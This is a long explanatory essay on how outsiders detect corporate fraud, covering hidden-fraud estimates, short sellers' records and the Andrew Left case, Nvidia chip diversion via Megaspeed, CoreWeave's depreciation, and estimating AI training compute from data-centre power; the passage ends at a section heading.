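Studies of exposed frauds leave out the ones that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. After Enron collapsed, all these clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors had strong reasons to look closely at the accounts.

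The researchers counted frauds that had begun before this extra scrutiny and compared Andersen's former clients with other companies. Suppose each group has 1,000 companies and the same number of frauds. If 30 frauds come to light among Andersen's former clients and 10 among the others, ordinary scrutiny exposes at most a third of frauds. The share is lower if the extra scrutiny missed some, because each group then has more than 30.

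The real data gave different answers for different kinds of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Estimated share that comes out in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud in general | 47% |
| Cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement | 52% |

The researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They rely mainly on the top two rows because their method works best for those kinds of misconduct. To estimate the total amount of fraud, they divided the share of companies exposed by the chance of exposure:

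share committing fraud = share exposed / chance of exposure ≈ 3.3% / 0.33 = 10%

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. It also estimates that 41% misreport something in their accounts, not counting clerical errors.

An earlier draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) put the chance of exposure at a quarter and the share of fraudulent companies at one in seven. Both versions imply that 3–4% of companies commit frauds that later come out. Nearly all of the difference in their estimates of the share of fraudulent companies therefore comes from the estimated chance of exposure, which nobody can observe directly.

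The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies support this assumption, since they found that Andersen's clients corrected their accounts no more often than similar companies did. A jury did convict Andersen itself, but for obstruction of justice rather than bad auditing, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

The new auditors' caution seems a bigger problem. After Enron, an auditor taking on one of Andersen's clients had good reason to report even borderline problems, to avoid being blamed for them later. If many of the extra cases were borderline, the chance of exposing a real fraud would be higher than a third.

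If the estimate that a third of frauds come out is roughly right, though, outsiders expose a much smaller share of all frauds than of known ones. Journalists exposed 13% of the frauds that came out, or about 4% of all frauds. Short sellers exposed about 11%, which is also roughly 4% of all frauds. Even employees, who exposed more frauds than any other group in the table, caught only about 6% of the total.

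### How a short seller can usually be right and still miss most frauds

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies are committing fraud. A careful short seller publishes 20 reports, each accusing a different company, and 16 are correct. These numbers are invented.

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She publishes a report | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| She publishes nothing | 84 | 896 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

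She is right in 80% of her reports but misses 84% of the frauds. Her accusations therefore deserve to be taken seriously, but her silence is only weak evidence that a company is honest. Each company has a 10% chance of being a fraud before she publishes anything, and a company she hasn't accused afterwards still has an 8.6% chance (84/980).

Her accuracy is also hard to measure from outside. Suppose 33 of the 100 frauds eventually come out, including 12 of the 16 she correctly reported. A researcher who checks all 20 of her reports will find 12 confirmed and put her accuracy at 60% instead of 80%, because the other four frauds she reported never came out. Someone who remembers only the famous cases will think she is always right. A researcher who starts from the exposed frauds will find that she reported 12 of the 33, or 36%, which is more than twice the 16% of all frauds that she actually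 reported.

Wirecard and Luckin are famous because the accusations were correct and the companies collapsed. Few people remember a short seller's attack on a company that survived, whether or not the company was honest. Two successes are therefore no basis for estimating how often such accusations are right.

### Anonymous attacks followed by a recovery

*Short and Distort* (2020), by the Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts, examined 1,720 attacks on medium-sized and large companies, all published under pseudonyms between 2010 and 2017. The title refers to the practice of betting against a company and then spreading false or misleading claims about it. On average, the share price fell after an attack and then recovered sharply.

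He also found signs that the authors had traded options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Suppose an author buys puts on a $60 share and publishes an alarming article. The share drops to $54, the author sells the puts at a profit, and a week later the share is back at $60. Readers who sold at $54 as a precaution have lost $6 a share.

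Mitts estimated that the attacks distorted the companies' market values by a total of $20.1 billion, or nearly $12 million per attack. He also compared writing styles and found evidence that authors switched to a new pseudonym when readers stopped trusting the old one. Someone who publishes under his own name can't so easily escape the damage that bad calls do to his reputation.

The recoveries are good evidence that many of these attacks misled investors. If the articles had mostly contained true bad news, prices should have stayed down on average. But a recovery doesn't prove that any particular accusation was false, because investors may wrongly believe the company's denial. Wirecard's share price recovered within a few months of the FT's Singapore articles, so anyone judging them by the price at that point would have wrongly counted them as a false alarm.

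Anonymous authors aren't always manipulators. The Luckin report was anonymous and its count was accurate, though Muddy Waters had staked its reputation on it. The attacks in Mitts's sample were published only under pseudonyms, so his results can't be applied directly to well-known short sellers.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

Well-known short sellers can mislead people too. In July 2024, US authorities charged Andrew Left of Citron, who had defended Luckin, with securities fraud. On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 counts, one for taking part in a fraudulent scheme and 12 for particular trades, and acquitted him on the other four.

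Prosecutors said Left took a position in a company's shares, made a public statement that moved the price, and then quickly closed the position without making this clear to his followers. He often published a target price far from the current one. Law Street Media's *When Wall Street’s Watchdogs Become the Suspects* reports that he frequently closed his position long before the shares reached that target. According to the Justice Department, he once made a public statement about his position in a company after closing most of it earlier that day.

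Suppose a short seller sells shares short at $60 and announces that they are worth $20. The price falls to $54 and he immediately buys the shares back, making $6 on each. His followers see the $20 target, assume he is still waiting for it, and sell short at $54. If the price returns to $60, they lose $6 a share. The shares might be worth $20, but his followers didn't know that he had already closed his position.

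Prosecutors used Left's private messages to argue that this was deliberate. After a quick trade in Cronos Group, a cannabis company, he wrote that making money from the small investors who followed his comments was like taking "candy from a baby". The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026) reports that Left was also accused of giving hedge funds advance notice of his reports for a share of their profits and hiding the payments with false invoices. Another accusation was that he gave the impression he managed other people's money, although Citron never had outside investors. Estimates of what he made from the scheme range from $16 million to $21 million.

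The case against Left did not depend on showing that his reports were false. The law firm Fenwick calls it the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller that focused on his trading rather than on false research. Fenwick also notes that regulators later looked into some of his targets for fraudulent practices. Left was right about Valeant, a drug company he accused of accounting irregularities more than ten years ago.

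The verdict is therefore weak evidence about how often short sellers are wrong, because an author's honesty about his trades doesn't determine whether his report about the company is accurate.

Left's lawyers are trying to overturn the verdict. They requested a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated form and found him guilty on an 18th count, lying to a federal agent, which was never part of the trial (Bloomberg Law, *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error*, 2026).

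His more recent argument concerns the finance chief of Grand Canyon Education, who testified that Left had made false statements about the company. In August 2026 the company disclosed that the authorities were investigating trades in its shares by someone who didn't work there. It later put the finance chief on leave, though nobody has publicly accused him of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say the finance chief was the only prosecution witness who tied Left to false statements rather than omissions, and that the jury should have heard about the investigation.

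The judge had planned to sentence Left on 31 August. By November she had moved the sentencing to 8 December and scheduled a hearing for 1 December on the request for a new trial. Protos' *AMD loses $67 billion over China concerns* also gives 8 December as the sentencing date. Left faces up to 25 years in prison.

### The short sellers' reply

Left says he believed what he published and had no duty to hold a position for any set time afterwards. "Not once did anyone say I lied," he wrote after the verdict, according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. He also argues that forcing people to disclose their trades would discourage them from publishing true information. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence", according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short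 Sellers*.

Short sellers can have honest reasons to close their positions quickly. The price may rise again, and much of the expected fall may already have happened once the news is public. A rule that forced them to hold their positions until the price reached their target would make careful research much riskier, and fewer people would pay for it.

But it is easy for short sellers to tell readers that they may exit quickly. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Muddy Waters had already warned readers that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its short position after publishing. After Left's indictment, it added "possibly all". This weakens Left's claim that disclosure would stop the flow of true information, although short sellers could still reasonably fear that prosecutors will scrutinize every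 fast trade.

The evidence that short sellers are well informed is better than the evidence about their published reports. *Which Shorts Are Informed?* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2008) studied short sales on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2004. Heavily shorted shares did worse than lightly shorted ones by an average of 1.16% over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for risk. When institutions such as investment funds did the shorting, the gap was 1.43%.

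Most of these short sellers presumably published nothing, so they couldn't have caused the fall by frightening readers. Still, 1.16% of a $60 share is only 70 cents, which a short seller can earn by noticing that sales are slowing or the price is a little too high, without finding any fraud. The study supports the view that short sellers are well informed on average, but because it averages across all short sales, it can't show whether a particular accusation of invented revenue is right.

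The US government also relies on short sellers to some extent. According to Law Street Media, it investigates companies they have accused and sometimes pays them whistleblower rewards. These rewards are some evidence that short sellers' information can be useful, but only successful cases earn them.

### What makes a report checkable

Readers who can't estimate how often short sellers are right can still check a particular report, and the most useful thing its authors can publish is data that others can test. Sceptical investors could use the lists of Luckin's shops and Wirecard's supposed customers to test the claims without trusting the authors, their sources or anyone who had shorted the shares.

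The method also has to be clear enough to repeat. Anyone with a few hundred observers could have counted Luckin's customers again, and counting at even a few shops would have given a rough check. A report based on an unnamed former employee or a document that nobody else can see may still be true, but readers have to rely on the author's reputation.

When an author discloses a financial position, readers can see why the author might exaggerate. In November 2026 the news and investment firm Hunterbrook published a critical report on the chipmaker AMD and stated that its fund was "short AMD and long a basket of comparable securities". The fund would therefore gain if AMD's shares did worse than those of similar companies. To judge that incentive fully, readers would also need to know how large the bet was, how soon the fund might close it, and whether anyone else had paid to see the report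 early.

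## What have short sellers and journalists found about AI chips and data centres?

Short sellers and reporters have found good evidence that a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, paid billions of dollars in advance to use Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Much of the money went to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed sent chips on to China, though Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that somebody is smuggling them there. Other outsiders have questioned whether all the chips sold are running, and whether the companies that rent them out make a profit. None of this work tested a developer's figure for training compute.

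### How Chinese demand can disappear from Nvidia's sales figures

In April 2025 the US tightened its export controls, which effectively stopped Nvidia from selling AI chips to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion in inventory of the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an investors' conference that the company was "100% out of China".

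This could be true of direct sales even if Chinese companies were still using large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Suppose a server maker in California buys $100 million of chips, builds them into servers and sells the servers to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them over the internet to a company in Beijing. *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* (Maher, 2026) explains that Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its customer's headquarters. Nvidia would therefore count the $100 million as a US sale.

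Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad legally. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), explains that US rules did not fully cover such arrangements until recently. Chip diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to receive them, was illegal. Investors can add rented and smuggled chips together to estimate how much Nvidia depends on China, but anyone checking whether the law was broken has to count them separately.

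### Culper's estimate that China drove over 20% of revenue

On 13 May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller based in New York, announced that it was betting against Nvidia. It estimated that demand from China still generated more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the fiscal year to late January 2026, through diverted and rented chips.

Some of the support for this percentage was out of date. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reproduces Culper's summary, which cites a Wells Fargo note that China had made up 20–25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue before the restrictions. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese demand accounted for at least 25% of Nvidia's chips and up to 40% of its revenue, but he can have had only a few months of evidence from after April. A former director-level employee told Culper that the share was still 20–40%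 after the restrictions, but readers can't check this because Culper didn't name the employee.

Culper traced shipments worth much less than its estimated total. Nvidia's computing revenue for the year was well over $100 billion, so Culper's share of above 20% would be more than $20 billion. Trade records showed that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $4.6 billion of goods over 14 months. Another $260 million of equipment went to Novagate, a firm that Culper suspected of being a Megaspeed offshoot. Adding the $2.5 billion of servers in a US smuggling case brings the sum to about $7.4 billion. That figure is too high, because some of these shipments fell outside the fiscal year and the prices include parts that Nvidia didn't make.

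The estimate could still be right, because Chinese companies also rented chips from other cloud firms and Nvidia could sell the H20 in China for roughly the first ten weeks of the fiscal year. But the trade records alone account for far less than 20%.

### Who paid for Megaspeed's servers

Culper's evidence about Megaspeed was much stronger, because most of it came from filings that anyone could obtain in Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed's balance sheet total grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later.

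Nearly all of the increase came from $2.9 billion of "refundable deposits received" from a source that Megaspeed didn't name. Megaspeed's subsidiaries owed it the same amount, so it had evidently passed the money on to them. According to Maher, Speedmatrix added about $1.9 billion of equipment in 2024, almost all of it servers.

To identify the depositor, Culper looked at who had a claim on Speedmatrix's assets. In June 2024, two months before it started operating, Speedmatrix pledged its business as security to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Apex's accounts for March 2025 showed $4.1 billion of advance payments and $4.2 billion of loans from Alibaba. Culper concluded that Alibaba had secretly financed Megaspeed.

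Each document was consistent with this, but none named Apex as the source of Megaspeed's deposits. Better evidence came in December 2026, when Reuters reviewed records of 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. One entry involving Apex recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another recorded a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

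Both come to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware. The arrangement would then look less like ordinary rental than like Alibaba buying servers and leaving them in Megaspeed's name. This could matter legally, because US rules from 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips that others acquired for Chinese firms.

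The payments could also have an innocent explanation. Data centre firms and their customers commonly use such advance payments, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The same person confirmed that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies and had taken a pledge over some of their assets. A customer paying that much in advance would want security.

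The records reviewed by Reuters covered $13.3 billion of contracts (the headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars). They include deposits, loans and data centre agreements as well as equipment orders, so the same servers may appear more than once, and the total isn't the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. The records don't show who used the computing power or whether any hardware reached China.

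### The supplier, and the evidence for smuggling

About $4.0 billion of Speedmatrix's imports came from Aivres Systems, a server maker in California. Aivres was called Inspur Systems until the US put its Chinese parent group, Inspur, on a trade blacklist in 2023. Inspur Group still owns about a third of Aivres's parent, less than the 50% at which the restrictions would also apply to Aivres. Culper described Aivres as effectively a supply channel for China, but did not accuse it of operating illegally.

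Culper had weaker evidence that servers were physically moved to China. In April 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain, reportedly stopped renting space to Megaspeed without giving a reason. One unnamed source told Culper that Megaspeed had installed "dummy servers" there and diverted the real hardware. US prosecutors had described the same trick in the smuggling case against three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. That makes the allegation plausible, but the source could also have read about the trick in the news.

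Dummy servers also mean that visiting a data centre may not be enough to verify its computing capacity. In the Wirecard case, KPMG's staff visited a bank branch and were still misled about the money. An inspector who sees the right number of racks can likewise be fooled, unless she can log in to the machines or open them.

Culper's sources argued that Nvidia had better ways to find missing servers, such as checking their internet addresses and how long they take to reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from the Malaysian state of Johor, so a message from Johor to a server in Shenzhen and the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds in total. A reply within five milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen. A slow reply is weaker evidence of where a server is, since networks can be slow for many reasons.

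### What reporters had already found, and what the companies replied

The New York Times reported seven months before Culper that US authorities were investigating Megaspeed. The Times found that the company had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Tom's Hardware also reported that Bloomberg later found a gap between the hardware Megaspeed had imported and the data centre capacity it had declared.

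Culper mainly added the financing trail to Alibaba, trade records covering a longer period and the links to Novagate. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit networks, later traced other diverted chips through public records and described Megaspeed's ultimate ownership as opaque. It considered its findings an underestimate because it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

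Nvidia had defended Megaspeed before Culper Research published anything. In a statement that Culper quoted, Nvidia said Megaspeed belonged entirely to a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. The statement did not rule out Chinese financing. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion".

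Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has also said it was investigating suspected diversion itself and had offered to cooperate with US authorities, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*.

### The investigation and the changes at Nvidia

The US Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, well before the articles and Culper's report. By May 2025 it had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June officials visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times finding that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed.

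In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked the Commerce investigators for a meeting, which alarmed some of them because they hadn't ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the investigation. The New York Times did not find that Nvidia had improperly influenced this decision.

Both departments confirmed the investigation on 17 November 2026, according to Reuters's *Nvidia CFO says 'everything is intact' as CEO Huang denies sharing secrets* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for any item covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse it. The rule, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), refers to a "significant risk"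 of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but doesn't state that they diverted anything. Alibaba called the listing of Apex an error and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November after press reports about his personal conduct, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for his return, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

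Culper had criticised Huang's closeness to Megaspeed's management, but it had not reported the matters that led to his resignation. It also could not have prompted an investigation that began two years earlier. Its report may have added to the pressure to blacklist Megaspeed, though the listing came more than six months later, during the public row over Huang and after the Treasury secretary had complained publicly about the delay.

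### What Huang told Congress

Huang answered questions from two House committees in private on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December. He told the senators that computers containing Nvidia chips "are being smuggled" into China. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that he blamed companies several steps down the chain from Nvidia's own customers. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

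His written evidence was more careful. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. This could be true even if a customer was smuggling chips, as long as Nvidia didn't believe it was. He also said he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. CBS News reports that during questioning he accepted that it might have been doing so in 2025.

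When the senators pressed him on the "no sell" list, Huang said Teter had told him that Nvidia banned Megaspeed after some of Megaspeed's employees objected to an inspection of their systems. Their objection doesn't prove that servers were missing. But five months after the ban, Huang assured the public that Nvidia's checks had found no diversion, without mentioning that Megaspeed, its largest customer in South-East Asia, had resisted an inspection. He testified that he couldn't recall when he had learned of the ban, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

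By the end of the hearing, the main claims had very different degrees of support:

| Claim | Status on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apex paid Megaspeed and others billions of dollars in advance | Well supported by filings, internal records and a person familiar with the deal |
| Somebody is smuggling Nvidia chips into China | Huang admitted it |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Alleged; the Justice Department is investigating and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
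| Nvidia sold restricted chips to customers it believed were smuggling | Alleged; Huang denies it |
| China drove over 20% of fiscal 2026 computing revenue | Culper's estimate, neither admitted nor proved |

The senators' concerns didn't depend on the 20% estimate being right. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, treated smuggling and remote access by Chinese developers as equally unacceptable. Investors, however, need to know the true share, because if it was 5%, losing it would hardly matter to a company that can sell every chip it makes.

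### Did the bet against Nvidia pay off?

Nvidia's shares rose about 2.7% on the day Culper published. Hong (2026) calculated in *Meet the research firm that shorted Nvidia for 'a significant China problem'* that by mid-November they were 27.9% below their May high of $235.74. But Reuters mentions a peak in October and a loss of about a quarter of the shares' value in November alone, so someone who sold short in May and held on had probably made nothing by October.

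Nobody outside Culper knows whether it kept its short position. Culper warned readers in its terms that it was likely to trade immediately after publishing and might change its position at any time, and it did not answer Fortune's question about its returns. The share price is also a poor test of the report, because investors in November were reacting to Huang's departure, possible new export rules and worries about AI spending, as well as to Megaspeed.

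Muddy Waters, which had publicised the Luckin report, gave readers less to check in its own note on Nvidia in November 2026. The firm raised a question it couldn't answer and planned to close most of its bet. Nobody can prove a question false, so a short seller risks less by asking one than by naming companies and amounts. The question may still push the share price down for long enough for the short seller to make money.

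### Super Micro's accounts and its servers

Hindenburg Research, a short seller that has since closed, published a report on Super Micro on 27 August 2024. Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Hindenburg accused it of manipulating its accounts, failing to disclose dealings with related companies, and letting its equipment reach Russia despite export controls. The next day Super Micro announced that it would file its annual report late.

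EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor in October 2024, writing that it could no longer rely on what the company's managers and audit committee told it and didn't want its name associated with the accounts. The resignation looked like strong support for Hindenburg's report, though the report can't have been what first made EY suspicious, because EY had raised its concerns with the audit committee in late July, a month before Hindenburg published.

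A committee appointed by Super Micro's board reported in December 2024 that it had found no evidence of misconduct by managers. A new auditor, BDO, approved the delayed accounts in February 2025, and the company did not have to correct its earlier figures, although it admitted weaknesses in its internal controls. The committee worked for the board, so its conclusion isn't fully independent. Still, the main accounting allegation remains unproved, whereas Luckin's board confirmed the fraud at Luckin within months.

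In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, with routing about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a South-East Asian front company. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says it was a victim, and the indictment doesn't accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*.

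These charges concern where servers went, not whether Super Micro reported false profits, so they do not prove that Hindenburg was right. A company can send real servers to a forbidden buyer and still record the sale at the correct amount.

### Are all the chips in working data centres?

Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with its data centre capacity to test whether the company had room for its chips. In September 2026 Ed Zitron, a writer known for his criticism of the AI industry, tried to reconcile the number of chips sold across the whole market with the data centres in operation.

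The reasoning is simple, but the inputs are complicated. In an invented example, a supplier has sold a million chips, and each needs 2 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Together they need 2 gigawatts. If outsiders can find only 1.5 gigawatts of working data centres, a quarter of the chips seem to be missing.

A gap like this doesn't show that the sales were false. Some chips may be on their way to customers, or stored in a warehouse until a building gets its electricity connection. Others may be in data centres that nobody has counted, or in China. The size of the gap also depends heavily on how much power each chip needs. At 1.5 kilowatts each instead of 2, the million chips would need only 1.5 gigawatts, and the gap would disappear.

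Zitron's kind of reconciliation is therefore more useful for finding places to investigate than for proving fraud. It works better for a single company, because an investigator can ask where that company keeps particular servers. At Megaspeed, for example, an unexplained gap was a reason to inspect.

### CoreWeave and the cost of ageing chips

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips and listed its shares on Nasdaq in March 2025. Short sellers accept that it has the chips and the customers, but they doubt that it can earn enough to replace the chips and repay the money it borrowed to buy them.

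Kerrisdale Capital disclosed a bet against CoreWeave's shares in September 2025 and argued that the company was using debt to build a rental business that competitors could easily copy. Jim Chanos, a short seller famous for betting against Enron, has also questioned whether CoreWeave can earn a profit after accounting for the depreciation of its chips.

The dispute depends largely on depreciation, the part of a machine's price that a company counts as a cost each year. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Suppose a company like it buys $6 billion of servers and earns $1.5 billion a year from them after paying for power, staff and other running costs:

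| Assumed useful life | Depreciation per year | Profit before interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.0bn | $0.5bn |
| 4 years | $1.5bn | $0 |
| 3 years | $2.0bn | –$0.5bn |

If the company borrowed the full $6 billion at 8%, it would also pay $480 million a year in interest. Even with a six-year life, this would leave only $20 million.

The servers, the customers and the $1.5 billion are real in all three rows. The profit differs because it depends on a guess about how long the servers will be worth renting. Nvidia releases faster chips every year or two, which is a reason to assume a short life. But older chips can still do useful work, and a customer with a long contract has to keep paying even after faster ones come out.

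Outsiders can test the guess by watching what old chips rent and resell for, and whether customers renew. This takes years, and even an honest company's guess may turn out to be wrong. Wirecard's cash was different because the banks could say immediately whether it existed.

### Training compute

Culper and the journalists followed chips and money, Hindenburg examined a server maker's accounts, Zitron looked at total capacity, and CoreWeave's critics looked at profit. None of them compared a developer's stated training compute with an independent measurement.

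It is hard to estimate training compute from their findings. Even if Reuters had obtained the exact location of all 615 systems in Apex's deposit, it wouldn't know whether customers used them to train one large model, train twenty small ones, or run finished models for the public. It would also need to know how long each training run lasted and how much of the chips' computing capacity it used.

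## Could an outsider measure training compute as Luckin's customers were counted?

An outsider can usually estimate how much power a large data centre has for its chips to within about 40%, but can't see how many of those chips a particular training run used or how efficiently it used them. For a 100-megawatt site, estimates of the run's compute could therefore range from roughly 4 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider couldn't tell whether it crossed California's threshold of 10²⁶. Luckin's observers had an easier task because they could watch the sales themselves.

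### The formula

Training compute is the product of five factors:

training compute = chips × maximum speed × utilisation × time × share of the cluster

A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task, and the share is the fraction of those chips used for the training run. Because the factors are multiplied, overestimating any one of them by a factor of two doubles the result.

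| Factor | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cooling equipment, power permits, shipment records | Chips in storage, dummy servers |
| Maximum speed | The manufacturer's data sheet | The exact mix of chips and the number format |
| Utilisation | Results that other developers have published | The figure for this run |
| Time | When the site opened and when the model came out | When the run started and ended |
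| Share of the cluster | Almost nothing | What every other chip was doing |

Dates at least limit how long a training run could have lasted. If a site starts operating on 1 March and the developer releases the model on 1 September, a run at that site lasted at most 184 days. A leak could supply any of the five factors, though outsiders would have to decide whether to believe it.

### Estimating a site's power from its fans

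Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates for the world's largest AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. They look for a building with cooling equipment outside, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, since a warehouse or factory rarely has all three.

The cooling equipment is the most useful for measuring power. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how many chips it can run. The researchers count the cooling units, count and measure their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. Then they calculate:

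IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

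Permits are also useful without the images. A US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and size. Operators often install enough generators to back up the whole site, but they increasingly install fewer at the largest AI data centres, so an outsider who relied on generators alone could underestimate the site's power capacity.

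Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out whether a site is running and what power equipment it has. A thermal image of a hot generator is good evidence that the generator is producing electricity, but the image can't show whether the site's chips are training a model, answering users' questions or doing something else.

The method can give badly wrong figures if the researchers misidentify the equipment. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

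Combining several kinds of evidence gives a better answer. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Overall, the researchers expect 80% of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If they estimated 100 megawatts, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 megawatts. Where they had another figure to compare with, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But they had adjusted the model using some of the same figures, so it may be less accurate at a new site.

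Epoch AI publishes its reasoning, which makes its estimates easier to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, uses satellite images as Epoch AI does but sells its model to companies instead of publishing it. The federation also notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so someone repeating the work would still have to learn to recognise the equipment.

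### From megawatts to chips

An outsider who knows the power still has to work out how many chips it supports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which would make it about 1.5 kilowatts. The example below uses 1.4 kilowatts.

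AI chips vary widely in how much work they do with the same electricity. To compare them, Epoch AI converts a site's total maximum speed into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt, for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Google's newer chips should raise Omaha to nearly 2,300 per megawatt by late 2028.

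A satellite image of the cooling equipment doesn't show which chips are inside. If the company hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips the owner had recently received, assuming that chips start running about three months after they are sold. Shipment records like those for Megaspeed can identify the hardware more precisely, but few sites have records that clear.

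Maximum speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. The H100's maximum is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed because it believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Someone who combines the 8-bit speed with a utilisation figure measured against the 16-bit speed will get a total about twice as high as it should be.

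### Sites that outsiders may never find

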